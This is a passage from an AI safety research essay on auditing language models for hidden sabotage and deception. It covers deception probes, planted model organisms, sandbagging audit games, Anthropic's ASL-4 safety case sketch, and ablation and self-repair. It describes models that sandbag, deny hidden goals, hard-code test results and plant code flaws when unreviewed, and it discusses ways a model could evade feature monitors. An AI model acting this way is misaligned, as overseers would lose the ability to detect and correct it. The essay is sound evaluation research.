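In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Dictionaries with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while explaining 71% of the variance.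 The fourth recovered 43%.

None of this undermines a positive finding that researchers have checked by steering. OpenAI compared its steering results with the typical effects of random features, and a feature that reliably makes a model misbehave is informative however the dictionary was made. A search that finds nothing can't be checked this way. If the dictionary has no feature for the coding model's prediction that nobody will look, sensible descriptions of the other features won't show that it is missing.

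### Learning from examples that predate the danger

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten deception datasets and tested them on the rest. These probes were nearly perfect on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information in a form that a linear probe could read. The standard probe, trained only on the honest and deceptive instructions, did much worse, averaging 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.80. But the researchers used each dataset's labels to make that choice, and an auditor could do the same only if she already had labelled examples of the coding model's deception. The researchers' experiments on synthetic data do suggest that knowing the type of deception in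 advance is often enough to beat the standard probe.

Good examples of deception for training a probe are hard to get. Smith and colleagues examined a common test in which the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. A probe trained on such answers may learn to detect fiction instead of deception, and earlier deception probes flagged harmless role-play.

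A different weakness of deliberately trained examples is that they might be much easier to detect than a habit the coding model had picked up gradually. In Anthropic's experiment, the best of 1,000 random directions detected the 2024 prompts nearly as well as the designed probe, because the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was so large in the model's activations that many directions would pick it up. Anthropic acknowledged that this might be an artefact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor.

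### Recognising it in deployment

Suppose the auditor trains a good probe on tasks where the prompt states that no reviewer is assigned. In real use, the model might infer the same thing from a late-night deadline or a history of changes that nobody commented on, and its activations might then point in a different direction. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues, for example, scored 0.98 on lies that the model was explicitly instructed to tell, but 0.37, worse than chance, on one set of lies told under pressure.

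Further training can change the model after the auditor has fitted her probe. Activations can also change so that a detector classifies them as harmless while the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues point out that these failures are silent, since a monitor that has stopped tracking its target looks the same as one whose target is absent.

### The team that checked 1,000 features

Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which several of these assumptions fail together. A developer fine-tunes a model for safety. Its safety team then picks the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes causally to deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. The conclusion is wrong because features with innocent descriptions, which the team never examined, were influencing the deceptive behaviour.

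In both of OpenAI's studies, the feature that did most to cause misbehaviour was most active on long passages of political argument. A team looking for deception and choosing features by what they respond to could well have missed it. Choosing features by description is normal practice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* takes the 200 features per subject area whose activity rose most, then selects from them by hand, giving priority to descriptions that mention things like manipulation or harmful content. This is a reasonable way to find some of the causes of a known problem, but a poor basis for saying that no others exist.

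The team has learned little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the dictionary contains the features the danger uses, a 50% chance that the team's selection then includes them, and a 90% chance that the team then recognises them. The search has a sensitivity of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result lowers a 20% probability of danger to 16%. Studying the 1,000 features more carefully would barely help, since even perfect recognition would leave the probability at about 16%. Checking the whole dictionary, with the same 90% chance of recognising the features, would lower it to 11%.

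Calling the model "safer" also compares it with its version before the fine-tuning. The team can't say that anything improved unless it ran the same search on that version. If that search found suspicious features that are now gone, the fine-tuning may have removed the danger, or the behaviour may now depend on features that the team didn't select.

Barez and colleagues recommend that a report state how much of the model the analysts examined and limit its claim accordingly. The team could truthfully have written that none of the 1,000 features chosen for their apparent relevance to malice contributed to deception in its tests. To say how reassuring that result is, the team would need to run the same search on model organisms and replace the invented percentages with measured ones.

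## Detection rates on models with deliberately hidden problems

Researchers replace invented percentages like these with measured ones by hiding a problem in a model on purpose and counting how often a search finds it. In the most favourable experiments, detectors now catch more than 90% of the lies in the test. In others, they do no better than chance. One detector has produced both results on the same model.

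### Probes for lies and sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent result in *Telling FIBS*. They collected about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, and trained probes on up to 153,000 of them. To avoid judging the model's intentions, they mostly chose falsehoods that can be identified from the conversation, such as a false report of what a tool had returned.

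The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. Some agents were also instructed to complete a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything like that, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Across 14 sabotage scenarios, the best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions. The gap could be much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. For one agent, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was at least 25 percentage points higher with the best probe than with a strong outside model.

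Probes outperformed behavioural monitoring here and used a fraction of the compute. But the monitors had no access to the agents' reasoning, and the agents were sabotaging because they were instructed to.

A second test more closely resembled the coding model case. The researchers took eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and asked each about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUC of 90% or more for five of the eight. The AUC was 81% and 83% for two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately did badly at maths. That last model may have lacked access to information about its habit when asked, since the AUC rose to 93% once the researchers showed it an example.

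A much simpler measure did just as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This measure needs a model's output probabilities but not its activations, so reading the internals gave no overall advantage on hidden goals. Both methods require the auditor to know which goal to ask about.

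The probe worked on the eighth model only when the model's instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. In that case, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, and the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. For free users, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. Perhaps those denials are not lies, but the model would still promote Bird Labs to the next enterprise customer. Similarly, if the coding model sabotages only unreviewed work, a probe might find nothing wrong on reviewed work.

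### Earlier probes and their failures

Anthropic's 2024 probes were nearly perfect at detecting the "sleeper agent" that wrote flawed code when told it was a particular year, but that model's backdoor may have been unusually easy to detect. Smith and colleagues also question whether such a model is strategically deceptive, since it may only be acting on a conditioned reflex.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried linear probes on more elaborate deception. It trained the probes on pairs of prompts in which a model pretended to be honest or dishonest, and reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. If an auditor used the probes as a single test and started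 with a 20% probability that a model was dangerous, the correction would raise the probability of danger after a clean result from 1.0% to 6.3%.

The probes did worse on lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built 13 model organisms that discuss their hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it in their answers. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. On ordinary models told to lie, the detectors that read activations or output probabilities scored 0.81–0.85. On the trained organisms, an Apollo-style probe and an older classifier based on output probabilities both fell to about 0.5, and a new probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, though this was partly because the researchers had used the same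 reasoning to verify the organisms' beliefs.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these organisms four months later. Some of the difference may come from the measure, because AUC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold and balanced accuracy does. But they also trained their probes on far more varied data, and on the sabotage scenarios the probes were still improving at the largest amount of data tested. This counts against Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that developers should build separate probes for specific threats instead of a universal detector. It also means that a poor result for one probe doesn't show that probes in general work poorly.

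A high AUC can hide low sensitivity. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements with an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the researchers allowed a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% when they allowed 1%. (The probe read the activations of one model as it processed transcripts written by another, so it could only pick up what was visible in the text.)

These figures come from only a few distinct problems. The 13 organisms of Cooney and colleagues are seven behaviours trained into two similar base models, with one combination left out. Two of the seven are mirror images, the belief that the user is female and the belief that the user is male. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the seven and added Bird Labs, so the two studies cover seven hidden problems if the mirror images count as one. These seven are not a random sample of the dangers that matter, but even if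 they were, a detector that caught all of them could still have a miss rate of up to 35%, at 95% confidence.

### Audits without a known suspect

Auditing the coding model without knowing what it might be hiding is harder than testing it with a probe. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how well an AI investigator can do this. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

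The investigator, a small language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens per audit before listing ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target model then continued outside its usual role as an assistant.

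Tools that used the models' internals did worse than behavioural tools when the investigator's budget was equal, although the best behavioural tool also used extra computing power for the second model. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, the internals-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

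The internal tools sometimes found evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder turned up features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the detection rates depend on both the tool and the investigator. The rates also can't be used directly in the posterior formula, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it was looking for one, so the experiment provides no false-alarm rate.

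Human teams had played a similar game in 2025, when Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of pleasing the system that scored its answers during training. Three of four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams used several techniques, including inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the game doesn't show that internal tools would beat behavioural ones given equal effort. It also tested only one problem in one model.

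### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a tougher game, which included harmless models that looked suspicious. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, named Cedar and Oak, hid their abilities during tests by performing worse than they could unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding their abilities.

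The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Its deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its mind.

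With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its hidden abilities, which exposed it. The same technique would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time. The technique also improved some of the harmless models, so it was better at removing the problem than at detecting it.

Here the probes were more informative than the behavioural methods, but the team did not put equal effort into the two. The final game had only two sandbagging models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate detection rates from so few. Detection rates also depend on how hard someone has tried to defeat the detector. The red team had made an easier set of models for a trial game. Using only behavioural methods, the blue team found one of the two sandbaggers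 in that set, with no false positives.

### A comparison with equal evidence

A fair comparison of internal and behavioural methods must give both the same evidence about the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* with 720 small models, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging is off and oversight is low, much like the coding model's rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict the rest.

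For the models that had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. For those that gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

This is the cleanest evidence that internal tools can help when a model doesn't explain itself truthfully, but the benefit was small. Although there were 720 models, they all had the same kind of problem, a rule that checks between one and four facts in a fixed list of ten.

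### How the training of a model organism affects the result

How researchers plant a problem can matter as much as the tool they use to look for it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of tools that examine a model's internals varied greatly between training methods.

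Szablewski and colleagues added quirks to finished models in the usual way, but also tested mixing them into the data of an earlier training stage, which is closer to how a real problem might arise. This often made the quirk harder to find. Training a fresh model to imitate one that already had the quirk usually hid it even better. These results suggest that detection rates on standard model organisms are too optimistic.

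A tool may also fail because planting the problem damaged the test model, and do better on a healthy model with the same problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. They took 80 of the models from *Pando*, which had lost some of their ability to chat, and retrained them with the same rules by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, tended to improve at revealing the rule. They found a similar correlation in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*.

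A more realistic model organism may therefore be easier or harder to interpret, depending on which aspect researchers make more realistic. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the benefits that tools show on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### The shortage of labelled examples

Measuring sensitivity also requires knowing which examples are deceptive. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that researchers had no examples they could confidently label as strategic deception.

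It is hard to tell whether a model's behaviour is a strategy or a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have learned to be harsh about some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the monitor is likely to notice and see whether the model's behaviour changes in response.

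The doubt about role-play in the secret-facility test also applies to Apollo's probes. In one test Apollo used, the model plays Alpha, a trading bot that trades on an insider tip and then has to report to its boss. The model may treat this as fiction too.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had really changed its belief about its identity. If so, a benchmark that labels the claim a lie because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations would count it as an error when a detector correctly classifies the claim as honest.

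They considered five ways around these obstacles and thought that none was sufficient:

- Look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues took this route, and accept that their probes do not target statements that are misleading but true.
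- Take the labels from the model's written reasoning. This works when a model spells out its plan, but it labels every silent deceiver as honest. A detector could score well by recognising only the deception that models put into words.
- Train a belief into the model, along with a tendency to deny it. Training may produce only a reflex, and researchers can't check for the belief by asking about it.
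- Study deception that arises by itself, especially in agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. Natural behaviour has even more possible explanations, though, and current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use.
- Hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on complex ones. They might, but nobody can test this without examples of the complex kind.

Later experiments have made some progress on the third and fourth. To check that a model believed its user was a woman, Cooney and colleagues asked it to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French. The model used feminine endings, although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in most of the seven earlier families of model organisms they surveyed. They point out that their approach is circular, because showing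 that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The approach therefore yields only organisms whose lies somebody can detect in at least one setting.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions, a form of deception that researchers had not planted. The probes had an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. This is encouraging, but avoiding a forbidden subject could easily be a trained habit that requires no plan to mislead.

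### What imperfect examples are good for

Defenders of model organisms can reply that a test can expose failures or rank methods without perfect examples. Smith and colleagues agree that the existing benchmarks are highly valuable. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that the detectors can contribute to an audit even if they only detect something correlated with lying. They think the weak hope remains plausible but the strong one is far from achievable.

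The reply is convincing about failures. The deception probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, which anyone using such probes needs to know, whatever the models in the game believed. Zhong and colleagues go further and argue that a tool that does poorly on a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model organism is the easier case, and Wang and colleagues' retraining experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption for the logit lens.

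The reply is weaker on the ranking of methods. In *AuditBench*, internal tools did better than ordinary chat on one group of models and worse on another group with the same 14 behaviours. A ranking from one group would have misled an auditor working on the other. An absence argument also needs a value for sensitivity, which a ranking doesn't provide.

### A clean result in numbers

The detection rates measured on the Bird Labs model can be used in the posterior formula. Suppose the coding model has a 20% prior probability of being dangerous. The auditor asks it whether it plants flaws, it says no, and a probe with a 2% false-alarm rate does not flag the answer. The probability of danger falls to 1.5% if the probe catches 94% of false denials, as it did with enterprise customers, but stays at 20% if the probe catches 2%, as it did with free users.

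The auditor doesn't know which of these cases she is in, because she doesn't know what would make the model act as a saboteur. If she thinks there is an even chance that her tests include the right conditions, the sensitivity is 48% and a clean result leaves a 12% probability of danger. A probe that caught every false denial under those conditions would lower this only to 11%. Testing the model in more varied conditions would help much more. If that raised the chance of including the right ones to 90%, a clean result from the original probe would lower the probability of danger to about 4%.

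## Showing that a feature is necessary for dangerous behaviour

The probe that caught the Bird Labs model's false denials worked only when the prompt had set off the hidden goal. If an auditor of the coding model could show that the model can't plant a flaw without activating something she monitors, she could leave the monitor running in deployment and would no longer have to guess which conditions trigger the danger. But she would have to establish that a particular feature is necessary for the sabotage.

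### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature F counts as "on" when its activity is above some threshold, and S stands for sabotage. F is sufficient for sabotage if the model sabotages whenever F is on (F → S). F is necessary if the model sabotages only when F is on (S → F), or equivalently, if it never sabotages while F is off (¬F → ¬S).

If the monitor doesn't fire, the auditor knows that F is off. She can infer from this that there is no sabotage only if F is necessary for sabotage. If F is merely sufficient, its being off rules out one way of planting flaws, but the model may have others. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of sabotage attempts in which F is on, which is 100% if F is necessary. She can also monitor several features at once, and then no single feature has to be necessary as long as every attempt turns on at least one of them.

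Steering tests sufficiency. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for security vulnerabilities to a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote vulnerable code. This doesn't show whether the model could write such code with the feature off. To test necessity, a researcher takes a model that does plant flaws, ablates the feature and checks whether the flaws stop. (Researchers sometimes report that ablating a feature was "sufficient" to stop a behaviour, which is a claim that the feature was necessary.)

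Even if ablating a feature stops the dangerous behaviour, a monitor on that feature may not catch it. Ablation often sets the feature to zero, but a monitor raises an alarm only above its threshold. Suppose a feature F reaches 3 on ordinary code, the auditor sets the alarm at 5, and the model plants flaws with F at 4. Setting F to zero stops the flaws, but the monitor never detects them. The auditor should therefore also hold F just below 5 and check that the flaws stop there too.

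A monitor can detect sabotage without reading any of its causes. Sharkey and colleagues note that even shallow descriptions based on correlation could signal worrying cognition. A feature for "the customer would object to this" might activate only after the model has chosen the flaw, and a monitor could still use it to detect the flaw. But further training could remove that by-product and leave the sabotage intact. If every route to the sabotage runs through F, training can't remove F without stopping the sabotage, unless it also creates a new route.

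### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

Roger Grosse built an argument on this idea in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ASL-4 is one of the AI Safety Levels Anthropic uses to classify models by risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published the post in November 2024 as a set of hypothetical arguments about near-future models capable of sabotage. Grosse wrote parts of it as a future developer might, reporting experiments as if they had already succeeded.

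The sketch based on interpretability runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer trains a feature dictionary and looks for features that bear on sabotage, using automatic descriptions of the features and checking which ones activate when researchers instruct or perturb the model to misbehave.
2. The developer sorts these into two groups. Features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never activate in legitimate use. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. Deception might be one, since it is harmless when the model plays a liar in a party game.
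3. Researchers build model organisms that sabotage, and deactivate the features of concern. In the imagined result, this prevents the harmful behaviour in every organism.
4. In deployment, a monitor watches the features, and an alarm leads to a detailed analysis of the session. If the high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
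5. To validate the whole method, a red team tries to produce a misaligned model that can sabotage in some specific context without the tests detecting it.

The central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitor and the analysis that follows. If true, this would show that the model can't carry out sabotage undetected, but not that it lacks a mechanism for sabotage. If the monitor hasn't been triggered, that would mean only that the model hasn't yet attempted such behaviour.

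The sketch also requires that the developer never use the learned features in training, since training against a monitor could teach the model to evade it. Grosse considered it implausible that a model without such feedback could work out how to control its own activations on the first attempt, but conceded that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. A reader proposed testing this on existing models by asking for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models do better.

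Grosse did not think that any of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components*, a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, includes this disclaimer and most of the objections below, which readers raised. Some of these objections concerned steps that the central claim leaves out. For example, the people who analyse a flagged session have to recognise the sabotage and stop it before it does harm.

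### Sabotage by another route

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the ablation results to the central claim. One commenter accepted that ablation gives some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but saw no reason to think it shows that sabotage is impossible without them. A model might use some other combination of features, a feature the researchers missed, or a mechanism that doesn't consist of features in any useful sense. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, because more capable models will presumably have more ways to cause harm.

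Suppose the coding model could plant flaws by two routes. Route A runs through a feature F for "I am harming this customer on purpose". Route B bypasses F and runs through two ordinary features, "this code handles logins" and "no reviewer is assigned", which together lead the model to leave out a security check.

The auditor builds eight model organisms by training them on examples of a spiteful programmer, and all eight use route A. When she ablates F in each, the flaws stop. The deployed model learned the behaviour in some other way and uses route B.

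| Model | Route | Flaws in unreviewed login code | Same, with F ablated | Monitor on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight organisms | A | 60% | 0% | Alarm |
| Deployed model | B | 60% | 60% | Silent |

All her experiments gave correct results about the model organisms. She would need the ablation in the bottom row to correct her conclusion, but she can't run it because she has never caught the deployed model planting a flaw.

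She could look for route B directly by holding F at zero in one of the organisms and training it to plant flaws again. If it relearns the habit within a few steps, another route is easy to reach and she can't rely much on F. If it doesn't relearn the habit even after long training, she has some evidence that sabotage is hard without F. A red team in Grosse's validation game would do something similar by trying to build a saboteur that the monitor misses. The team's failure would be more reassuring than results from several organisms that nobody designed to evade detection, but how reassuring would depend on the team's skill and effort.

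### How confident a good result should make the developer

Another participant in the discussion replied that ablation could still justify considerable confidence if a single feature proved necessary for every case of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if the researchers found it with very little tuning on those cases. The participant would then be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model in deployment. If a detection also produced compelling evidence and led to a shutdown, the risk from the deployment would fall more than fivefold.

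That seems a fair estimate of what such a result would be worth, but the remaining 20% shouldn't be treated as an independent chance of failure on each attempt. If the doubt is whether the model uses another route, a monitor that misses the first attempt will probably miss the rest.

Diversity matters because the argument treats the deployed model as one more draw from the population of organisms. The sketch has only three organisms, and a commenter guessed that this leaves roughly a one-third chance that the monitoring fails completely in deployment. After n successes in a row, the rule (n + 1)/(n + 2) estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds, so three successes leave a 1 in 5 chance of failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. Both figures assume that the organisms are independent draws, and how realistic the organisms are matters at least as much as how many there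 are.

The condition about tuning guards against coincidence. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant feature has a 1% chance of stopping an organism's sabotage by accident, perhaps by damaging something else the task needs. If the auditor picks one feature in advance, the chance that it passes by accident in three organisms is one in a million. If she instead tries all ten million features in a dictionary and keeps those that stop the sabotage in all three, she should expect about ten to pass by accident. Both figures assume that accidents in different organisms are independent, which is optimistic. A commenter who raised this concern as "training on test" worried that a set of detectors might stop the known organisms from misbehaving in their particular settings but fail everywhere else.

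The participant who gave the 80% figure doubted that researchers would find a feature that met both conditions. A second worry was false alarms. If a company runs ten million sessions and withdraws the model after five alarms on high-concern features, a false-alarm rate of one in two million would be enough to expect a withdrawal. The last worry was that the organisms might be scheming, and might all route their sabotage through one feature to make the developer monitor the wrong thing. The participant thought this would be hard for models at that level, but wanted an evaluation to check whether they could do it.

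### Learning a feature that almost never activates

Feature dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and high-concern features, by design, hardly ever activate in ordinary use. A rarer feature would work better as an alarm but is harder to learn.

The researchers therefore need data in which the model represents harmful intent. They might train the dictionary on the model before its safety training, when such features may be more active, and hope that the features survive that training. Or they could record activations while the model reads transcripts of sabotage that someone else wrote, though the model may not represent reading about a harmful plan the same way as having one. Prompting the model to misbehave is closer to real sabotage, but a developer doesn't want a model that will attempt something catastrophic on request. All three methods depend on the same features being active when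 the model starts sabotage by itself. Researchers could collect enough evidence to think this likely, but it would be difficult to be highly confident.

Medium-concern features are easier to learn because harmless situations activate them. A dictionary could learn a deception feature from party games and role-play, and researchers could then test whether the same feature activates when the model assures a customer that flawed code is safe. However, a monitor that uses this feature must also avoid flagging harmless deception, such as bluffing in a party game.

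A reply in defence of the sketch agreed that finding high-concern features was an open problem and that single features might never be reliable enough. It suggested a rule that combines several features, such as raising an alarm when "intent to carry out a harmful plan" is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms from fiction, but it would also prevent the alarm if the coding model planted its flaws while playing a character.

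Anthropic has since written safety cases for real models. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes the one for Claude Opus 4, which took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. Working on real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. According to *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic argued for a later model, Opus 4.6, that simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring and outside testing had turned up no evidence of danger. This is a much weaker claim than saying that sabotage would have to trigger a particular monitor.

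### Self-repair after ablation

Language models have redundant mechanisms, at least for ordinary predictions. In 2022, Kevin Wang and co-authors disabled the attention heads that normally did a task in the small model GPT-2, and found that "backup" heads did more of it. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.) One suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might make it less dependent on any one part.

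In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the score, or logit, of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output.

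The later layers were compensating. In one example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Late MLP layers, which normally push the score of the leading word down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues illustrated the extreme case with a toy network in which an input u sets a component x, so that normally x = u, and the output is

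y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Suppose a component x supplies the whole output y in the intact network. If x is set to zero, another component f supplies the output instead, so y doesn't change and x looks useless. A small effect from ablating a component therefore doesn't show that the component is unimportant.

Later layers can hide most of a feature's influence by partly compensating for its ablation. Suppose the coding model is choosing between a flawed line and a sound one, the flawed line's logit is 3 higher, and F adds 4 to this difference. The model picks the flawed line 95% of the time. Ablating F would cut this to 27% without compensation, but only to 86% if later layers restored 70% of the loss, and the auditor might conclude that F hardly mattered.

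In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on general text, instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

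Perhaps 30% of the effect came from rescaling rather than from backups. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into a prediction. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including other components' support for the same word. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially strongly. Zero-ablating one head in a small model could even raise the score of the correct word when the head had been supporting it. An auditor should therefore repeat a test of necessity with mean and resampled ablation before trusting the result.

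Self-repair affects an absence argument differently depending on whether the developer suppresses the feature F or only monitors it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes using interpretability to remove misalignment from using it only to detect misalignment. If the developer suppresses F permanently, a backup route could still produce the sabotage. If the developer only monitors F, the backup may never be used, because the main route still works. But its existence shows that the model can carry out the sabotage without F, and further training might make the backup the normal route.

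The auditor could ablate several features together to look for backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, has nearly 600 trillion pairs. If the auditor tests only the features that look relevant, they again face the problem of choosing them.

Neither set of experiments involved deception, and both measured the effect on the next word. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features have backups, as attention layers do. A later experiment on Google's Gemma 3, described in *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3*, came closer to testing dangerous behaviour. It used ten contrasting pairs of texts to isolate features for a personal intent to commit murder, then steered them to make the model choose murder less often in test scenarios. No setting brought the murder rate close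 enough to zero without breaking a significant number of answers. The model may have had another route to the same choice, or the features may also have carried something it needed to write coherent answers. An auditor who counted the broken answers as harmless would have overestimated how necessary the features were.

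## Bounding what the unexplained part of a model can do

An auditor who can't identify the dangerous mechanism can instead remove every part of the model that she understands or suspects, then measure how much dangerous ability is left. For example, if the rest of a coding model can't plant a working flaw in code, she doesn't need to know what the remaining parts contain.

She has to choose carefully which parts to cut. Suppose the model's coding skill lies in parts that she understands, and its judgement that nobody will check the code lies in the unexplained remainder. If she cuts out everything she understands, the remainder can't write code, so it plants no flaws. But the developer will deploy the whole model, which is still dangerous. A more useful cut removes the suspicious parts and keeps the ordinary coding skills, because the developer could deploy the model that is left.

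### When the result is an upper bound

Suppose the intact model can sneak a flaw past a reviewer in 60% of tasks when told to try, and the cut model manages it in 2%. A test of ability naturally gives a lower bound, since the model may be able to do more than the test got out of it. The auditor can treat 2% as an upper bound for deployment only if four things hold:

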